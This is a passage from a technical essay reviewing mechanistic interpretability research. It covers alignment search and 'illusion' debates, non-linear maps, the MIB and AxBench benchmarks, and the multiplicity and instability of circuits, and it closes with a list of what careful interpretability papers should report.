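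When the network runs on x = 1, its activations are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the activation for x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons raises both by 2, giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third neuron's activation from x = 5 would give the same output. The patch uses the difference in the first neuron between the two inputs to change the second neuron. The second neuron then changes the output through a pathway that is inactive when the network runs normally.

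Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work by Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, with no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used alignment search to look for this variable in that MLP's activations. Each activation has 3,072 entries, which the model compresses to 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on later computation. The table shows the results of patching the learned direction with and without the part that has no effect. A drop of more than 100% in the model's preference for the correct name means that it came to prefer the wrong one on average.

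| What they patched | Drop in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without the ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when a part of it that should make no difference is removed. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a genuine success for alignment search.

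Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that inputs naturally cause variation in dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction can have an ineffective part. They demonstrate this with the third neuron in the toy network. Removing the ineffective part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so this test would classify the neuron that really carries the signal as an illusion.

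This calculation is wrong because it leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues scale it back to length 1, which makes the output 5. Rescaling therefore weakens Wu and colleagues' case, although they say in a footnote that it would strengthen it. The dormant direction also passes the test after rescaling, since this network has only one output and therefore only one direction that affects it. So the toy network can't show whether the test is good.

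The reply is stronger on the experiments. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they would read that as a failure to find the variable. A drop in preference can also sound larger than it is. If the model's confidence in the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, its preference halves but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three shifts of this size could together change the answer. In a factual recall experiment, they also trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will probably not work for other facts.

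Requiring high accuracy on held-out examples is ordinary good practice and would have ruled out the MLP direction, but not the dormant pathway in the toy network, which gives the right answer every time. It is also hard to explain away the fact that patching the MLP direction halves the model's preference when patching the whole component has no such effect. Comparing the learned direction with the whole component is worth doing and takes only one more patch.

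### Can a flexible map find any algorithm?

Alignment search normally uses a rotation, which is linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a non-linear map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm for the task it performs. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm. The map can then work like a lookup table that identifies the input from its activation and selects a new activation that leads to the required output.

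They also trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a task like the one with Mary and John. The maps reached near-perfect interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress during training. These results are reassuring about rotations, but Sutter and colleagues note that the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so the maps may have learned some of the task too.

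When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the non-linear map failed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also base their reply on generalization. They accept the theorem, and they accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the network's behavior. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation, because people want explanations that predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and compares the two results. The same algorithm should work when arrows replace the faces. A map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to generalize in this way.

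This is a sensible answer, but it means that a high interchange score is not enough. Geiger and colleagues don't say which maps researchers should allow, and they expect this to vary between systems and tasks. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the variable has a linear representation, and otherwise see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. A researcher can test the map on new kinds of input and repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy scores as well, the map itself has probably learned the task.

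### Matching the method to the goal

Mueller and colleagues use their three multiple-choice examples to show how the advice applies.

The company that wants to predict failures has no hypothesis to test, so "The Quest for the Right Mediator" recommends an unsupervised search over directions, such as SAE features, because it can find mechanisms that nobody expected. The company then needs people or another model to label the features, and the labels are often inaccurate. It may also have to repeat the work if it fine-tunes the model. Neurons need no additional training, and the 2026 results on MLP activations make them a more serious alternative than the survey suggests.

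For an engineer who wants to correct wrong answers, the advice is to test every layer, or every attention and MLP block, and then edit the weights in the ones that matter for the task. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the place where a causal search locates a fact is not always the best place to edit it, an important caveat that the survey gives only in a footnote. One explanation, from Makelov and colleagues, is that an edit can activate a dormant pathway in a layer whether or not that layer stores the fact. The engineer should therefore try the edit in several layers and compare the results, including any damage to other answers.

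For the question about truthfulness, Mueller and colleagues suggest training probes on each layer if the researcher can only label statements as true or false. Alignment search is more precise, but it requires pairs of inputs that differ only in truthfulness, and these are hard to write. Changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Spain" makes the sentence false but also less familiar, so the researcher could mistake a direction that tracks familiarity for one that tracks truth.

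## Testing whether one kind of unit is better than another

Two studies can disagree about which unit is best because they differ in some other way. This happened when Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues each compared SAE features with neurons. A fair comparison holds the model, task, counterfactual inputs and metric fixed.

The counterfactual inputs largely determine which task the study is about. For example, "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". If the counterfactual input makes Mary the giver, the search finds whatever makes the model choose Mary over John. If it puts in a random name, the search finds whatever makes the model choose Mary over a random person. The metric also affects the result. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction looks important if the measure is the model's preference, but negligible if it is the share of answers that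 switch.

### A shared benchmark

In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), Mueller and colleagues fix all four. The tasks are completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, and answering grade-school science questions. Researchers had already studied the first two heavily, and the team added the other two because hardly anyone had studied them. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and a small model trained to contain a known circuit for the name task, so that researchers can check a method's answer against that circuit.

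MIB has two tracks. The first compares methods for finding a circuit for a task, and the second compares methods for finding one variable of a hypothesized algorithm, such as the carried 1 in addition. Anyone can submit a method, and the leaderboard scores it on private test data.

### Scoring circuits

Most circuits in MIB consist of edges, which are connections between components such as attention heads and MLPs. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from the counterfactual input.

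Faithfulness, f, is the same ratio that Marks and colleagues used. It is the fraction of the gap in m between the empty circuit and the full model that the circuit closes, where m is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two candidate answers. Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 2 points higher than "John", so m = 2. In the empty circuit, every component has its counterfactual value, so "John" scores 2 points higher and m = −2. A circuit with m = 1 closes 3 points of this 4-point gap, so f = 0.75. f can be above 1 if the circuit leaves out components that push toward the wrong answer.

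A single circuit size could favor one method over another, so Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. If f were 0.75 for the smaller half of the sizes and 1.25 for the larger half, CPR would be 1.0 and CMD would be 0.25.

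CPR is the right score for finding the parts that help the model do the task, while CMD suits explaining everything the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance. Both scores give little information about circuits small enough for a person to read, because the size axis is linear. A method that recovered nothing below 1% of the edges and everything above it would still have a CMD of only about 0.01.

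The table gives CMD for the name task and the easier science questions. The last column, for the model with the known circuit, gives the probability that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it, so higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Llama, names | Llama, science | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
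| Patching each edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | | | 0.28 |
| One-step gradient estimate | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | | | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients, whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient attribution and learned masks did best overall. Whole components did worse than edges, partly because including a component counts as including all of its outgoing edges.

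Patching each edge did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that it measures every indirect effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that the effect of removing one edge is an imperfect guide to the effect of removing many.

Replacing activations with their mean instead of their counterfactual value raised the one-step estimate's CMD on GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.29. But MIB also uses counterfactual values to test the circuits, which favors methods that use them to find circuits. The mean version was slightly better at recovering the known circuit, scoring 0.78 against 0.73. This comparison covers only one model and one task, but it suggests that the most faithful circuit isn't always the most accurate.

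### Scoring variables

For the multiple-choice tasks, Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the original question labels its options A, B, C and D, and the counterfactual input labels them Q, R, S and T and has the right answer in second place. Swapping in the position from the counterfactual should make the model answer B, while swapping in the letter should make it answer R. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, in percent.

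This track also includes questions about cities, where a swap should change one attribute and leave the others unchanged. Changing the continent of Paris, for example, shouldn't change its language. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The neurons in the table are entries of the residual stream.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
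| Answer position, color questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Answer position, easy science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carried one in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, but it is the only method here that uses the hypothesis to learn its directions, so supervision partly explains its lead over SAEs. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer because the researchers trained a mask to select from each in the same way. Across the 16 combinations of model and variable with results for both, SAE features never had a higher average score than neurons.

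This is strong evidence against using SAE features to isolate a variable the researcher already has in mind. It is weaker evidence against them in general, because people use SAEs mainly to get a small number of units they can understand, and the score doesn't measure how many units the mask selects or whether anyone can understand them.

The results give little support for the carried one, which the survey uses to explain alignment search. Accuracy was at chance on Gemma and only 65% in Llama's best layer. The models may not carry the one at all, or they may represent it non-linearly.

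### Results from other teams

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB, to which four teams submitted ten methods. One team averaged the edge scores from several methods and raised CPR on the GPT-2 name task from 1.85, for integrated gradients alone, to 2.43. A CPR that high means the circuits favor the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, so it is weak evidence that they explain the model. Another team kept only edges whose effect had a consistent sign when it resampled the data, and it got some of the best CMD scores.

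For variables, one team added non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama, average accuracy rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. Accuracy didn't improve for the carried 1; the simpler of the two methods scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that the map may itself have learned the variable, a problem Sutter and colleagues demonstrated on untrained models. The results don't include a control that would rule this out.

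### Steering and detection

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took a more practical approach in *AxBench*, testing whether a method could detect a concept in a text and steer a model to write about it. They used two sizes of Gemma 2, two layers in each, and 500 concepts per layer. Another language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

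| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The last five rows all use a single direction in the residual stream, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five, so how a researcher finds a direction matters a great deal. Detection scores are also a poor guide to steering scores. The probe was among the best at detection and the worst at steering. A classifier that only counted the words in the text, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914 on detection.

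Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels for the SAE features were at least partly responsible for the low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* and found that SAE features perform nearly as well as LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. This removes much of the case against the features themselves, but the procedure needs labeled data, which SAEs were largely meant to avoid.

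These benchmarks mostly measure faithfulness, sparsity or practical control, and only partly cover the survey's other criteria. MIB tests generality by trying circuits on new names, a small step away from the training data. The city questions test selectivity by checking a few attributes that should stay the same. None of the scores measures whether a person can understand the explanation.

### Many explanations for one small network

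A high score also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for the first without the second and the second without the first.

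Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched. Both algorithms fitted, with a total of 159 perfect alignments.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but more than one interpretation remained.

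These are toy networks, and XOR has only four basic inputs, so there is little data to rule out a wrong explanation. A language task has many more inputs, but a language model also has many more parts. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. I expect the problem to persist in language models, though nobody can count their circuits in this way.

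How much this matters depends on the goal. An engineer who wants to fix a model's answer can use any circuit that gives control over it. A company that wants to predict failures needs to choose its circuit more carefully, because two circuits that give the same results on every test example may differ on the next one.

### How stable are circuits?

In language models, researchers can at least check whether they find the same circuit twice. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks. They drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and used each one to search for a circuit. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of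 20 edges each that share 12 have an index of 12/28, or 0.43.

The average index was 0.56 for resampled datasets and about 0.8 for freshly generated examples or paraphrased prompts. The first figure may be lower because each resampled dataset repeats some of the original examples and leaves out roughly a third of them.

The search settings mattered even more. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama. Their index of 0.086 means that they shared only three edges, yet they matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 20% and 19% of inputs. The instability on the name task is less interesting because those circuits disagreed with the model on around 70% of inputs, and there is no reason to expect bad circuits to share edges.

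Part of the variation comes from the model. When the researchers patched each edge exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical edge varied between inputs by about half of its average size. With gradient estimates, the variation was often larger than the average effect. More data or better estimates could reduce some of this instability, but they can't help if several circuits fit equally well.

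### Stating the assumptions

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should state what would have to be true for their evidence to support their causal claim, a norm they borrow from econometrics. One assumption in activation patching is that the patch doesn't work through a dormant pathway, and a large effect on the output can't confirm this.

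They examined ten papers and found none with a section devoted to these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had one. The coders often disagreed about what counted as a partial statement. The audits are weak evidence about how common the problem is, but the recommendation doesn't depend on them.

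### Who decides what counts as a variable?

A more basic objection is that causal methods can't determine which variables a researcher should study. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has argued that it makes little sense to ask whether obesity causes death until someone specifies how a person's weight would change, since diet, surgery and illness may have different effects. Similarly, a claim that an attention head makes a model truthful depends on what "truthful" means. It could mean agreeing with the facts or with what appears most often in the training data, and testing each meaning requires different input pairs.

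On this view, the choice of variables is unavoidably subjective, and more precise interventions don't help. Researchers should instead define each variable in ordinary language, have people check by hand whether examples fit the definition, and publish the checking procedure so others can dispute it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) put more faith in formal methods in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They distinguish three kinds of claim, illustrated here with a model that refuses harmful requests:

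- An association: a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations.
- The effect of an intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses.
- A counterfactual: on this particular prompt, which got past the model's defenses, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method had shown. They accept that some of this wording is just convention in the field.

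They also want researchers to work out which explanations they could tell apart with their data. If positive reviews in the data are always about films and negative ones about restaurants, no method can separate sentiment from topic. A researcher who knows this can collect reviews that break the pattern, or at least predict that the result will fail on a positive restaurant review. Causal reasoning could help findings generalize in this way, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about the data that may be hard to check for a large model.

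The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Joshi and colleagues agree that interpretability has no true list of concepts to check against, and that people may project their own concepts onto a model. But skeptics go too far if they treat test results as subjective too. For example, people looked for a carried one in models because children learn to add that way, but MIB's tests gave little support to the idea that models use one.

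### What a careful paper should report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs. It recommends also running the whole analysis on a randomized network, to see whether the method finds an explanation where there is nothing to explain. Twenty randomized versions are enough for a basic significance test, and some kinds of randomization need no retraining.

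Together with the other recommendations and the problems above, this suggests that a paper should report:

- The goal, and whether the claim is about an association, the effect of an intervention or a full mechanism.
- The model, task, unit, counterfactual inputs and metric, including which vector the neurons come from and how the paper counts circuit size.
- Results for simple alternatives, such as random units, the whole vector, and neurons selected in the same way as the proposed units.
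- Results for a randomized network.
- How much the circuit changes across at least 100 resampled datasets and under other reasonable settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.
- Any other circuits or hypotheses that fit about as well.
- Performance on new kinds of input, and side effects on behavior that should have stayed the same.
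- How people checked the labels for features and variables.
- The main assumptions behind the causal claim, a test of at least one of them, and how the conclusion would change if they were false.
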